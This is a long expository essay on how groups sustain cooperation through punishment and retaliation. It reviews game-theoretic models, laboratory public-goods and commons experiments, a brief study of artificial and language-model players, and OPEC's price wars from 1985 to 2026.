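A group could also punish its second-order free riders. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed strategies that punish defectors, people who fail to punish defectors, and people who fail to punish those people in turn. If the penalty for not punishing exceeds what a person loses by punishing, everyone does better to take part. Once such a strategy is common, almost nobody gives cause for punishment, so punishers rarely have to act and lose little.

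The words in brackets in the title describe the drawback, which is that the argument applies whether or not the behaviour people enforce is useful. A group could also enforce overfishing or a pointless ritual, as long as breaking the rule left people worse off than following it. The folk theorem allows bad outcomes in the same way.

Sethi and Somanathan doubt that communities work like this. Some case studies they cite suggest that people are unlikely to sanction those who fail to punish, and others describe communities that explicitly rule out such sanctions. In their own model, enforcers fine only people who overuse the resource.

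### Waiting until enough others are willing

A player may also punish out of self-interest if cooperation would otherwise collapse. Two retaliators in the ten-player public good are in this position. If one of them became a bystander, greed would become profitable again, and the quitter's income would fall from 4 per round to 3.6 or less. With three retaliators, any one of them could quit and cooperation would survive.

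*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models people who interact in groups of 18 for 25 rounds on average. At the start, those willing to punish give up a small part of their payoff to signal it. If enough others signal too, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they defect and leave defectors alone. Nonpunishers defect until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.

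Signalling first lets a punisher avoid acting alone, and one who finds no allies loses only the payoff given up to send the signal. Each punisher also gives up less as more people join in, since a single target can do little against several opponents. In the main example, someone who punishes one defector alone gives up 1.5 times as much payoff as cooperating for a round requires. When four people punish the defector together, each gives up only about a tenth of what cooperating requires.

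A punisher earns more than a nonpunisher only in groups with exactly the required number of punishers, where cooperation depends on every one of them. With fewer, the signal is wasted, and with more, any one of them could stop punishing without affecting cooperation. As punishers spread, groups with exactly the right number become more common at first and then rarer, so the population can settle at a mix in which both types earn the same on average. People who cooperate but don't punish can enter this population, but they replace the nonpunishers who defect at the start rather than the punishers, because a group still needs enough punishers.

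When groups form at random, rare punishers still die out because they seldom meet one another. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then assumed an average relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for hunter-gatherer groups. Under that assumption, punishers who need one, two or three allies can spread from very small numbers if cooperation produces four times what cooperators give up, but not if it produces only twice what they give up. Four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to secure about two-thirds of the gains that groups with higher thresholds achieve.

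This is good evidence that a minority can sustain cooperation, but it depends on the total burden of punishing a defector falling as more people punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found that if the total burden stays the same however many people share it, punishers must be much more common to persist. Withholding works the other way, since each retaliator gains less from it as more join in.

Waiting for others can also backfire. In *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation*, Huang, Chen and Wang (2018) modelled groups of five in which some players always punish and others join only if enough players are already punishing. When one unconditional punisher was enough to bring in the others, 62.3 percent of possible starting populations evolved towards cooperation. When it took three, only 44.0 percent did. Without conditional punishers the figure was 51.5 percent,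 but that model had one fewer type of player, so the comparison is rough. Players who wait for three punishers in a group of five seldom see that many, and while they wait they are second-order free riders.

### Offenders who punish

*Cooperation and punishment in an adversarial game* (Short, Brantingham and D'Orsogna, 2010) models crime as a game in which each player decides whether to steal when it has the chance and whether to report a theft when it is the victim. These choices give four types of player, including the "informant", who both steals and reports other thieves. Surprisingly, these informants were a key to the emergence of a society without crime.

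In the game described in *Crime, punishment, and evolution in an adversarial game* (McBride, Kendall and colleagues, 2015), the probability that a victim's report leads to a conviction equals the share of the population who report crimes. After a conviction, the victim recovers the loss and the thief receives a penalty. If the report fails, the victim suffers a further loss, for example because the thief retaliates. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if enough other people do it.

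Suppose a victim loses 0.4 from a theft and the thief gains 0.2. A victim whose report fails loses another 0.1, and a convicted thief returns the 0.4 and loses a further 0.4 as a penalty. By the formulas, reporting is worthwhile once more than 20 percent of people report, and stealing is worthwhile as long as fewer than 50 percent do. If 30 percent report, the most profitable choice is to be an informant, who both steals and reports. As more people become informants, the share who report passes 50 percent and stealing stops being worthwhile. Informants thus bring the population from high crime to none, although each pursues only its own interest.

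Short and colleagues assumed that players imitate others. In their model, informants are enough to bring about the crime-free state, but it can also be reached without them. McBride and colleagues assumed instead that players choose their best response to the current population. In that model, the crime-free state can't be reached without informants, and having some doesn't guarantee it, because if too few people report at the start, reporting never becomes worthwhile. The second model fits the laboratory results better. D'Orsogna, Kendall and colleagues found in *Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation* (2013) that informants were even more important among human players than the original theory predicted.

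In Sethi and Somanathan's model, by contrast, adding defectors who punish other defectors makes no substantive difference. An enforcer in their commons always loses by punishing and gets nothing back, whereas a victim of theft in McBride and colleagues' model recovers the loss if enough others also report. McBride and colleagues stress that their game therefore has a coordination problem but no second-order free-rider problem. A commons could copy this incentive by giving the person who reports a breach part of the fine, though this would also reward false accusations.

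### Artificial players

Researchers have also studied this question with artificial players, whose motives they can choose. In 2018, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues trained groups of five programs to harvest apples, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left nearby. The programs could also fine one another. Programs rewarded only for their own harvest tended to strip the orchard. The group did much better if some programs' rewards also fell when they earned less than the others, which gave them a reason to fine those who took too much. One such program in five was enough to make a difference. Language models don't need this kind of training to acquire a motive, but they don't reliably take on the job either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let them choose between a public goods group with sanctions and one without. Some conventional models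 sustained high contributions, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often free rode.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests written strategies that everyone can read. In each encounter, a language model applies one player's strategy to the text of the other's to decide whether the first player splits a sum equally or takes all of it. When no player always takes, those who share unconditionally earn as much as those who share only with cooperators, so nothing maintains the threat against takers, just as nothing maintains the share of enforcers in a commons without defectors. Two of the nine strategies address this problem in opposite ways. "Cooperation coalition" takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with them, which makes unconditional generosity unprofitable. "Chivalry" treats each player as that player would treat an unconditionally generous one, so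 it punishes anyone who exploits the generous. The two strategies therefore punish each other, although both are meant to deter defectors.

When Glass modelled a population that strongly favours the more profitable strategies, about 80 percent of random starting mixtures led to a state where the coalition survived and the generous died out. In the other 20 percent, Chivalry survived and protected the generous. Total welfare differed by only 0.3 percent depending on which punisher survived. The coalition has the advantage partly because taking from the generous is profitable. Like a retaliator who withholds, it gains by punishing, and the losses fall on players who never broke the rule.

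## What have experiments with people found?

When people play a linear public goods game for several rounds and can respond to free riding only by contributing less themselves, contributions nearly always decline. It is impossible to tell why from the totals alone, because a retaliator who withholds looks the same as a free rider. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, distinguished the two by asking people in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

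The participants were 44 students at the University of Zurich, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and the marginal return was 0.4. Everyone chose a single contribution, then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each whole-number average the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three gave the single amount they had chosen. Every entry could therefore cost real money. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain by threatening the others or building a reputation.

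Of the 44 students, 22 gave more when the others gave more, and 13 always gave nothing. Six roughly matched the others up to ten tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three, one always gave a single token and two followed no clear pattern. Nobody gave everything regardless of what the others did, so this sample had none of the bystanders who keep contributing in the models, while mild retaliators were common. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) found similar shares among 140 students, with 55 percent conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders.

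With these shares, groups may often include enough conditional cooperators to meet the threshold for deterrence, but the threshold formula assumes that retaliators withhold everything after a breach, and most conditional cooperators adjust gradually. For example, in a group of four with a marginal return of 0.4, the formula requires two retaliators if δ is at least 0.75. If half of all people are conditional cooperators, a greedy player's three partners include at least two of them half the time.

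### How withholding spreads

Suppose one member of a group of four never contributes. The other three each give 20 tokens in the first round, and after that each gives the average of what their three partners gave in the previous round. Each is therefore responding partly to the free rider and partly to the other two retaliators. They give 13.3 tokens each in the second round, 8.9 in the third and 0.5 in the tenth. Over ten rounds the free rider earns 271 tokens, less than the 320 they would have earned if all four had contributed everything, but the other three earn only 212 each.

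Real conditional cooperators speed up the decline because they tend to give slightly less than the others. The 22 in Zurich gave more than the others' average in only about 12 percent of their table entries. If everyone gave 90 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that started at 20 tokens would fall to 7.7 by the tenth round, even with no free riders.

Fischbacher and Gächter tested whether this bias explains the decline. Their 140 participants filled in the same kind of table and also played ten ordinary rounds. In each round they predicted the others' average contribution, with a small bonus for accuracy. If the table reflects a stable preference, a person should give the amount it lists for the average they predicted.

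Contributions and predictions fell in all six sessions, and contributions were almost always lower than predictions. People updated their predictions towards what they had just seen. In simulations based on this behaviour, predictions fell only if contributions did, and contributions fell even when every member was an imperfect conditional cooperator.

A less likely explanation for the decline in cooperation is that people learn that free riding earns them more. The economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that cooperation resumed when a repeated game restarted, which wouldn't happen if people had just worked out their best strategy. He later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

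Fischbacher and Gächter also formed new groups after every round, and the same four people had less than a 3 percent chance of meeting again. Someone who withheld after a disappointing round was therefore mostly hurting people who had nothing to do with it. In another experiment, where nobody met the same person twice, James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis (2010) found that one person's contribution affected people up to three steps away. Over the course of the experiment, other players tripled each extra token given in the first round by giving more themselves. By the same reasoning, a token withheld as punishment would cost the population far more than one token.

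Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts (2011) found less contagion. They recruited people online, arranged them in networks of 24 and planted artificial players who either always gave everything or always gave nothing. People responded about as strongly to low contributors as to high ones, but the benefit of a generous player reached only its direct neighbours. How far withholding spreads seems to depend on the setting, although in both experiments it affected the people who saw it.

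Cooperation also depends on who is in the group. Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni (2005) sorted participants by how much they had contributed and told them that their new group consisted of like-minded people. Groups of cooperators sustained more cooperation than even the best randomly formed groups. The groups of free riders, too, cooperated a surprising amount until their cooperation collapsed near the end. People who care only about their own earnings can evidently see a reason to contribute while they could still lose earnings in future rounds.

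### Do people use trigger strategies?

A conditional cooperator who gives a bit less than the others may not be trying to change anyone's behaviour. Watabe (1992), in *Choice of strategies in a social dilemma*, asked participants in a repeated group dilemma to submit strategies, which shows what they intended. Most started with a generalised tit for tat, basing their choice on how many members had cooperated in the previous round. As the experiment went on, their strategies came closer to a trigger strategy that tolerates no defection. Watabe suggests that participants moved from simply cooperating to using their cooperation to get others to cooperate.

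Strict retaliation leaves no room for mistakes. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) studied how pairs handle them. In their main treatments, a computer reversed each intended move with a probability of one in eight. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate after the first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. This is close to the strategy recommended in theory for players who might be responding to a false alarm. Mistakes are easier to handle in pairs than in groups, though, because each player knows whose move caused the loss.

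### Overuse in a laboratory commons

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave groups of eight a common-pool resource in place of a public good. Each person divided a set of tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose average return fell as total use rose. If *X* is the group's total use, the resource paid the group

$$23X - \tfrac{1}{4}X^2$$

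and each token in the safe investment paid 5. The group does best with 36 tokens in the resource. In the one-round Nash equilibrium each person puts in eight, which makes 64, and the group gets only 39 percent of the largest possible gain over the safe investment.

In sessions where each person had 25 tokens and couldn't talk to the others, groups got just 21 percent. People repeatedly cut back when returns became poor, then increased their use again when returns recovered. Nobody could tell deliberate punishment from greed, and there was no agreement to enforce.

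A retaliator could in principle have been effective here, according to the formula. Suppose all eight members agree to put in 4.5 tokens each, so that each gains 40.5 units over the safe investment. A greedy member who puts in about 20 tokens gains 102. If one other member then retaliates with all 25 tokens, the most the greedy member can gain is 25, by putting in ten. One retaliator is therefore enough if δ is at least 0.8. The retaliator gains 62.5 during the punishment, more than under the agreement, while each bystander gains only 11. If each person has only ten tokens, three retaliators are needed, because each can add less to the overuse.

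People who reached an agreement rarely enforced it this way. Ostrom and her colleagues found that when a few members took slightly more than the group had agreed, the rest usually kept their own use near the agreed level or raised it a little, and did not abandon the agreement. Most of the improvement came from talking. The table shows what share of the largest possible gain the groups with 25 tokens achieved, before and after subtracting fines and the fees people paid to impose them.

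| What the group could do | Share of possible gain (%) | After fines and fees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Fine one another | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk repeatedly | 73 | 73 |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93 | 90 |

When people could fine each other but not talk, they used the resource better, but the fines cost more than the improvement was worth. People aimed most fines at heavy users, though some seem to have been blind revenge by people who had just paid a fine. Groups that agreed on both a level of use and a system of fines hardly needed the fines. That result may overstate the benefit of letting groups choose their own system, however, because groups willing to adopt fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

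### Fining the offender

In the public goods game, fines greatly raised contributions even when players couldn't talk. Fehr and Gächter had people play ten rounds in which they could pay to fine one another and ten in which they couldn't. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Without points | With points | Last round without points | Last round with points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
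| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New members each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

People received more punishment points the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. In the groups that stayed together, contributions rose from 7.5 to 17.0 tokens, which raised each member's earnings by 5.7 tokens a round before subtracting the cost of the punishment points. People also punished in groups whose members changed each round, where they could expect little benefit from doing so.

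In a 2002 experiment with 240 students, Fehr and Gächter changed the groups of four after every round so that nobody met the same person twice and punishers could not benefit later from having punished someone. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Over six rounds with punishment, 84 percent of participants punished someone at least once. In about three-quarters of the punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less than average. In the last round with punishment, 39 percent of participants contributed all their tokens, while in the last round without it, 59 percent contributed nothing.

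The punishers would never meet the offender again, so only the offender's later partners could gain from any improvement. Participants reported anger at free riders, and Fehr and Gächter considered this anger the likely motive for punishing. The motive need not be public-spirited. In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (2026), Balbuena, Kolla and Logan report prisoner's dilemma experiments with people and computers, and suggest that people high in psychopathy may help cooperation through their readiness to punish.

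The effectiveness of a fine matters as much as the willingness to impose it. Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann (2008) varied how much the offender lost for each unit spent on punishment, and contributions rose steadily with this amount. When it was too low, contributions declined much as they do without punishment, and the option to punish left people worse off. In the 2002 experiment, each token spent on punishment took three from the offender. At that rate, spending four tokens cancels the 12 that a person gains by withholding a full endowment of 20. One member can easily spend that much alone, but if members of the same group retaliated by withholding their own contributions, it would take two of them to cancel the gain.

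### One punisher or many

Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark Van Vugt (2009) compared public goods groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one designated member could. The single punisher raised cooperation to the same level as punishment by everyone, and the group's profits were higher. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that one enforcer is enough, but the punisher could punish the offender specifically, and the others knew that somebody was responsible for punishing. The design also avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because the punisher had no fellow punisher to leave the task to.

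It also helps if the punisher has the group's consent. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) ran a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, in which a monitor could fine participants. The farmers contributed more when they had elected the monitor than when a lottery had chosen one, although both kinds of monitor had the same powers.

When many people can punish, each tends not to reduce their own punishment enough. Kamei (2018), in *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment*, varied how many outside observers could punish players of a prisoner's dilemma. Each observer punished only slightly less when there were more of them, so total punishment rose substantially with their number. The two retaliators who deadlock a radio channel make a similar mistake, since neither allows for the other's actions.

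A group can limit the punishment of cooperators by requiring punishers to agree. Marco Casari and Luigi Luini (2009) compared ordinary punishment with a joint rule, under which a punishment took effect only if at least two members chose the same target. Groups cooperated more under the joint rule. The rule probably filters out personal grudges, because a member with a grudge against a cooperator would rarely find someone else who wanted to punish the same person.

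Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, let people choose between punishing others themselves and paying for a "police" that did it for them. Of the 20 groups of five, six could use only personal punishment, six only the police, and eight either. After two practice games, each group played 25 rounds. In every round, members could stay out for a guaranteed €0.40 or join a public goods game in which they contributed €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.1 and divided it equally among those who joined.

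Personal punishment cost the punisher €0.50 per offender and took €1.00 from each offender. Members decided whether to punish after seeing the contributions, but had to decide whether to pay €0.50 for the police before seeing them. Each person who paid for the police added €1.00 to every offender's fine, and the payment wasn't refunded if there were no offenders. Only people who failed to contribute faced fines in the first ten rounds, but in the last 15, people who contributed but didn't punish faced them too.

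In the first ten rounds, most participants cooperated and few punished. Where participants could both punish others themselves and use the police, they did little of either, yet they cooperated more than groups that had only the police. A few punishers were apparently enough, as one would expect from the payoffs. In a game with five participants, someone who withholds saves €0.50 and loses €0.31 from the pool, a net gain of €0.19, which is far less than a single fine of €1.00.

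The fines for not punishing changed this. A member who refused to pay for the police saved €0.50 but lost at least €1.00 if even one other member was paying. In the groups with both options, a majority paid in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and personal punishment almost disappeared. When all five members paid, they spent a total of €2.50 a round, five times what was needed to deter any one of them from withholding.

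People earned about €0.51 a round under this arrangement, roughly what the payoffs give if everyone contributes and pays for punishment. Full cooperation with no spending on punishment would have brought €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues argue that the groups traded efficiency for stability. The experiment shows how a rule against second-order free riding can leave a group stuck with more punishers than it needs. It doesn't show that organised punishment has to be this expensive, because the researchers deliberately chose an inefficient police to see whether people would prefer efficiency or stability.

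### Does punishing pay?

Several experiments in 2008 raised doubts about punishment as a basis for cooperation. Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues had 104 people in Boston play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. In some sessions, players could cooperate, defect or punish their partner by paying one unit to take four from them. Adding the option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent with one set of payoffs and from 43 to 60 percent with another. But average earnings didn't rise, and the people who earned the most hardly ever punished.

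The high earners retaliated by defecting in return, which saved them the cost of cooperating with a cheat. The result supports cheap retaliation over expensive retaliation, but only in pairs, where defecting hurts no bystanders. The effect of punishment on cooperation also depends on who is playing. Jia-Jia Wu and colleagues (2009) ran a similar experiment with students in Beijing and found that the option to punish left cooperation unchanged or reduced it.

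Punishers sometimes target cooperators as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. People in every city punished free riders, but in some cities they also often punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. People punished cooperators more often where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

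Some punishment of high contributors was probably revenge by people who suspected them of having punished earlier. Most designs prevent open revenge by hiding who punished whom or by ending the round after one stage of punishment. Nikiforakis (2008) added a second stage, in which people could punish those who had just punished them. They did so for about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions fell, and groups earned less than they did without any punishment. Enforcers in a real commons usually aren't protected from revenge as they are in most experiments. People who retaliate by withholding are harder to single out, but like the retaliators in the channel, they may still provoke more withholding.

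Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni (2010) gave participants unreliable information about one another's contributions. Participants kept punishing even when the information was worthless. With more than a little noise, punishment no longer produced high cooperation and made the groups poorer. Participants punished on much weaker evidence than the best trigger rules would require.

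### The gain over a longer game

Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) replied that most of these games were too short to show the benefit of punishment. They had 207 people play in groups of three, for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Over 10 rounds, punishing cost more than the added cooperation earned, but over 50 rounds, groups with punishment earned clearly more than groups without it. Once people expected to be fined for free riding, they contributed nearly everything and seldom had to punish.

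This agrees with the break-even rule for withholding. In a ten-round game, a group may spend several rounds establishing the threat and have little time left to benefit from it. The reply doesn't fully answer the other objections, because its participants could not strike back directly and were students in Nottingham, one of the cities where Herrmann and colleagues found little punishment of cooperators. In other settings, a longer game would give people more time to feud as well as to cooperate.

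Reviews of many experiments support the claim that punishment raises cooperation more strongly than the claim that it raises earnings. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 effect sizes from studies of rewards and punishments and found that both increased cooperation. Punishment worked better when it cost the punisher something, perhaps because a costly punishment shows that the punisher cares about the group. But they caution that incentives can be effective and still be inefficient, because of the cost of monitoring people and providing the incentives. Balliet and Van Lange (2013) later analyzed 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies with high trust.

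The results of older studies are hard to combine because each research team chose its own group size, game length and cost of punishment. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand and colleagues addressed this problem by varying 14 features of the game within a single project. They sampled 360 conditions and collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent.

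The best predictor of this effect was whether the group could communicate. The length of the game also mattered, as Gächter and his colleagues had argued, but how much a longer game helped depended on whether people could talk. The effects of several other features also depended on communication, which is probably why small experiments that changed one thing at a time reached such different conclusions. The results cover only fines, and none of the 360 conditions tested a few players who could retaliate only by withholding contributions while the rest of the group kept contributing.

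## What happened when oil producers, cartels and fishers retaliated?

Cartel members share a high price much as fishers share a fish stock. Each member supports the price by selling less than it could, but can earn more by selling a little extra while the others hold back. Suppose a small oil exporter sells a million barrels a day at $28, and selling another 100,000 would lower the world price by 20 cents. Ignoring production costs, the exporter gains $2.6 million a day by overproducing. If the other members together sell 15 million barrels a day, they lose $3 million a day. "Cooperation" here means only that members keep to their own agreement. The public usually gains when they break it, because customers pay less.

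Oil producers that retaliate by selling more lower the price for every member, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do.

### Saudi Arabia's response to cheating in 1985

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, introduced formal output quotas in April 1982. According to the economist James Griffin (1992), in *OPEC and World Oil Prices*, the group mostly stayed within its total quota until August 1985, but only because Saudi Arabia cut its output below its share to defend the official price. The other members persistently exceeded their quotas. Analysts call Saudi Arabia's role that of the swing producer.

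By August 1985, Saudi Arabia was producing 2.2 million barrels a day, or 15.1 percent of OPEC's output, although its quota entitled it to 27 percent. Members that cheated faced no penalty, since Saudi Arabia in principle cut its own output by a barrel for every extra barrel they sold.

Saudi Arabia then raised its output and began to sell its oil under "netback" contracts, which tied the price of crude to what refiners earned from the products. The price of oil fell from $28 a barrel in November 1985 to $12 in March 1986 (Griffin and Jones, 1986, *Falling Oil Prices*). The table combines Griffin's yearly prices with US government figures for Saudi output.

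| Year | Price per barrel (1990 dollars) | Saudi output (million barrels a day) | Value of output (million 1990 dollars a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30.56 | 3.4 | 104 |
| 1986 | 14.43 | 4.9 | 71 |
| 1987 | 18.65 | 4.3 | 80 |
| 1988 | 14.32 | 5.1 | 73 |
| 1989 | 17.59 | 5.1 | 90 |

The value of Saudi output fell by about a third in 1986 and was still below its 1985 level three years later. But by the summer of 1985 it was already below that year's average, at $62 million a day (2.2 million barrels at $28 each). At $12 a barrel, Saudi Arabia needed to sell 5.1 million barrels a day to earn the same, which is close to what it produced in 1986. Retaliation may therefore have cost the country little income compared with continuing to give way, although it had to pump more than twice as much oil.

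In *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, Griffin and Neilson (1994) use game theory to explain the timing of the collapse. They calculated what Saudi Arabia would have earned in the Cournot equilibrium, the one-round Nash equilibrium in which each producer chooses its best output given what the others produce. In the summer of 1985, Saudi Arabia's actual profits fell below that level, so the threat of returning to this equilibrium no longer gave it a reason to keep to the agreement. It raised its output, which drove the price down to the Cournot level. Griffin and Neilson conclude that it then followed a form of tit for tat, exceeding its quota when the others exceeded theirs by too much.

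With the first increase, Saudi Arabia was therefore at least partly withdrawing from a losing role. It would have had a reason to do this even with no hope of changing the other members' behaviour.

### Why the cheating continued

Compliance did not return for long. OPEC agreed on new quotas and a target price of $18 in December 1986. Prices recovered somewhat the next year but fell again in 1988. Griffin found that the other members overproduced throughout the period. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which had large reserves and the most to gain from a durable cartel, appeared to disregard their quotas in the late 1980s. Iraq named Kuwait's overproduction among its grievances before it invaded in August 1990.

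Griffin argues that one enforcer may be too few. If every member matched a breach in proportion to its own output, a cheater would gain nothing, but small producers may still profit if only Saudi Arabia responds. A calculation shows how large the difference is. It assumes that the price falls in proportion as OPEC's output rises, so that OPEC's total revenue stays constant, and it ignores production costs. In this example, a member with 5 percent of OPEC's output raises its production by 10 percent.

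| Response to the breach | Change in the offender's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nobody responds | +9.5% |
| Saudi Arabia, with 27 percent of output, also produces 10 percent more | +6.6% |
| Every member produces 10 percent more | 0 |

Acting alone, Saudi Arabia would have to increase its output by 35 percent to cancel one small producer's gain from exceeding its quota. The members that had kept to their quotas would then lose 9 percent of their revenue. If the price falls faster than output rises, as it did in 1986, both the offender and the retaliator lose more.

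An offender can also weaken the threat of retaliation by convincing the others that it won't back down. In Griffin's example, a producer announces that its quota is unjust and that it will exceed it by 500,000 barrels a day from now on. If the others believe this, they only hurt themselves by retaliating. Griffin adds that members easily find such justifications when the market is weak, and that OPEC's history after 1983 is full of them.

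Prices would probably have had to fall even if no OPEC member had cheated. Griffin estimates that the margin between price and cost was 78 percent of the price in 1985, but that 22 percent would have maximised the long-run profits of OPEC's core producers. High prices had reduced demand and brought in new oil from elsewhere, and OPEC's share of production outside the communist countries fell from above 60 percent in the 1970s to 42.2 percent in 1985. Saudi Arabia may also have wanted to discipline high-cost producers outside OPEC, such as Britain and Norway.

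OPEC's share recovered to 51.2 percent by 1990. The increase in output worked much better at winning back customers than at enforcing quotas.

### The price war of 2020

Saudi Arabia retaliated in the same way against Russia in 2020. Russia belonged to OPEC+, an alliance that OPEC formed with other producers in 2016. In early March, as the pandemic reduced demand, OPEC proposed that the alliance cut output by a further 1.5 million barrels a day, but Russia refused. Saudi Arabia lowered its prices that weekend and announced that it would supply 12.3 million barrels a day in April, up from about 9.7 million. The price of Brent crude fell by about a quarter in one day.

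On 12 April, the alliance agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, and Russia accepted a far larger reduction than the one it had rejected five weeks earlier. Russia had refused a new quota, partly because each cut by the alliance helped American shale producers, who cut nothing, but it had not broken an existing one. The war was therefore closer to a fight over the terms of the agreement than to punishment for breaking it, even though the outcome looks like a quick success for a single large retaliator.

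The pandemic also makes it hard to credit the retaliation for the cuts in output. World demand fell by more than 20 million barrels a day in April, about ten times as much as Saudi Arabia added to supply. Producers were running out of storage, and the United States was pressing them to agree. They would probably have cut output even if Saudi Arabia had done nothing in March.

Iraq and Nigeria at first produced more than their new quotas allowed, and the alliance responded by requiring members to make up for excess production with extra cuts in later months. Like the penalty in the Kyoto Protocol, this rule required larger cuts from offenders without letting the others cut less.

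### Opening the taps in 2025

Eight members of OPEC+ had voluntarily cut another 2.2 million barrels a day and planned to restore that output gradually. In April 2025, they unexpectedly decided to restore it faster. Saudi Arabia had spent months pressing Kazakhstan and Iraq to comply with their quotas and had threatened to increase production if they didn't. Three sources within the alliance told Reuters that the main reason for the decision was anger at Kazakhstan and other overproducers (*Seeking to punish cheaters, Saudi Arabia pushes OPEC+ to open oil taps*, 2025). They said Saudi Arabia might not reverse course even if prices fell further, although its budget required an oil price of around $90 a barrel.

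A second faster increase followed in May, and sources again described it as punishment, according to *OPEC+ To Further Speed Up Oil Output Hikes* (Astakhova and Ghaddar, 2025). By August, the eight had agreed to complete the restoration in six months instead of 18. S&P Global put the total at almost 2.5 million barrels a day, including a separate increase for the United Arab Emirates.

The results differed for the two main offenders, Iraq and Kazakhstan. Iraq trimmed its output in May 2025, and S&P Global estimated that by July it was producing 3.99 million barrels a day, 132,000 below its quota. Kazakhstan was still 274,000 barrels a day over its quota in May. Argus Media reported later that year that Iraq and Russia had made progress but that Kazakhstan's compliance had worsened despite repeated promises. The six countries that owed compensation had overproduced by an average of 252,000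 barrels a day since January 2024, compared with 305,000 in the previous schedule.

Kazakhstan's government said it could not order cuts at its largest fields, which foreign companies operate. True or not, this claim put Kazakhstan in the position of Griffin's immovable producer. Even Iraq's improvement is ambiguous, because the increases also raised the quotas of the countries that had exceeded them. BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC output hike boosts Saudi market share and political capital* (2025) found a gap of only about a million barrels a day between the group's output in March 2025, before the first increase, and its target for September. The gap was small because several members were already producing much of the oil that the new quotas allowed.

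Saudi Arabia had other reasons to produce more. Bousso (2025) pointed out in *Saudi plays short and long game with OPEC+ production gamble* that the country's share of world output had fallen from 13 to 11 percent, and that it had spare capacity while most of its partners did not. While the alliance held back 5.8 million barrels a day, output had soared in the United States, Canada and Guyana. In *OPEC+ to increase July supply by 411,000 bpd despite pushback from Russia*, MacDonald, El Wardany and colleagues (2025) cited officials who mentioned both punishing overproducers and recovering market share as motives.

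The timing suggests that the alliance had mixed motives. Anger at cheating may explain why the policy began in April 2025, but the pursuit of market share better explains why it continued. A retaliator that wanted only compliance would offer to stop once the offenders complied, but the alliance kept increasing output after Iraq's compliance had improved, and it didn't respond separately to Kazakhstan's continued overproduction.

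### OPEC+ at the end of 2026

The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) describes years of growing tension before the exit. A greedy radio that leaves its cell must find another channel, but an oil producer that leaves a cartel still sells into the same market. It can benefit from the remaining members' restraint even though it no longer has a quota to follow.

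The Emirates produced 3.917 million barrels of oil a day in September, 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed, according to OPEC figures reported in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The Emirates' national oil company disputes the data. How much of the increase came from leaving OPEC is also unclear, because the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began at the end of February, had disrupted exports across the Gulf. One analyst mainly credited the Emirates' willingness to take risks and resume shipments early.

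The remaining members finished restoring another 1.65 million barrels a day in September 2026. About 2 million barrels a day of older cuts still applied, according to Times of Oman's *Opec+ set to keep December oil output targets unchanged* (2026), but the war kept most Gulf producers below their targets anyway. Output below a quota doesn't show that a country is complying if it cannot export more. A retaliator that has trouble shipping its oil also cannot threaten to flood the market.

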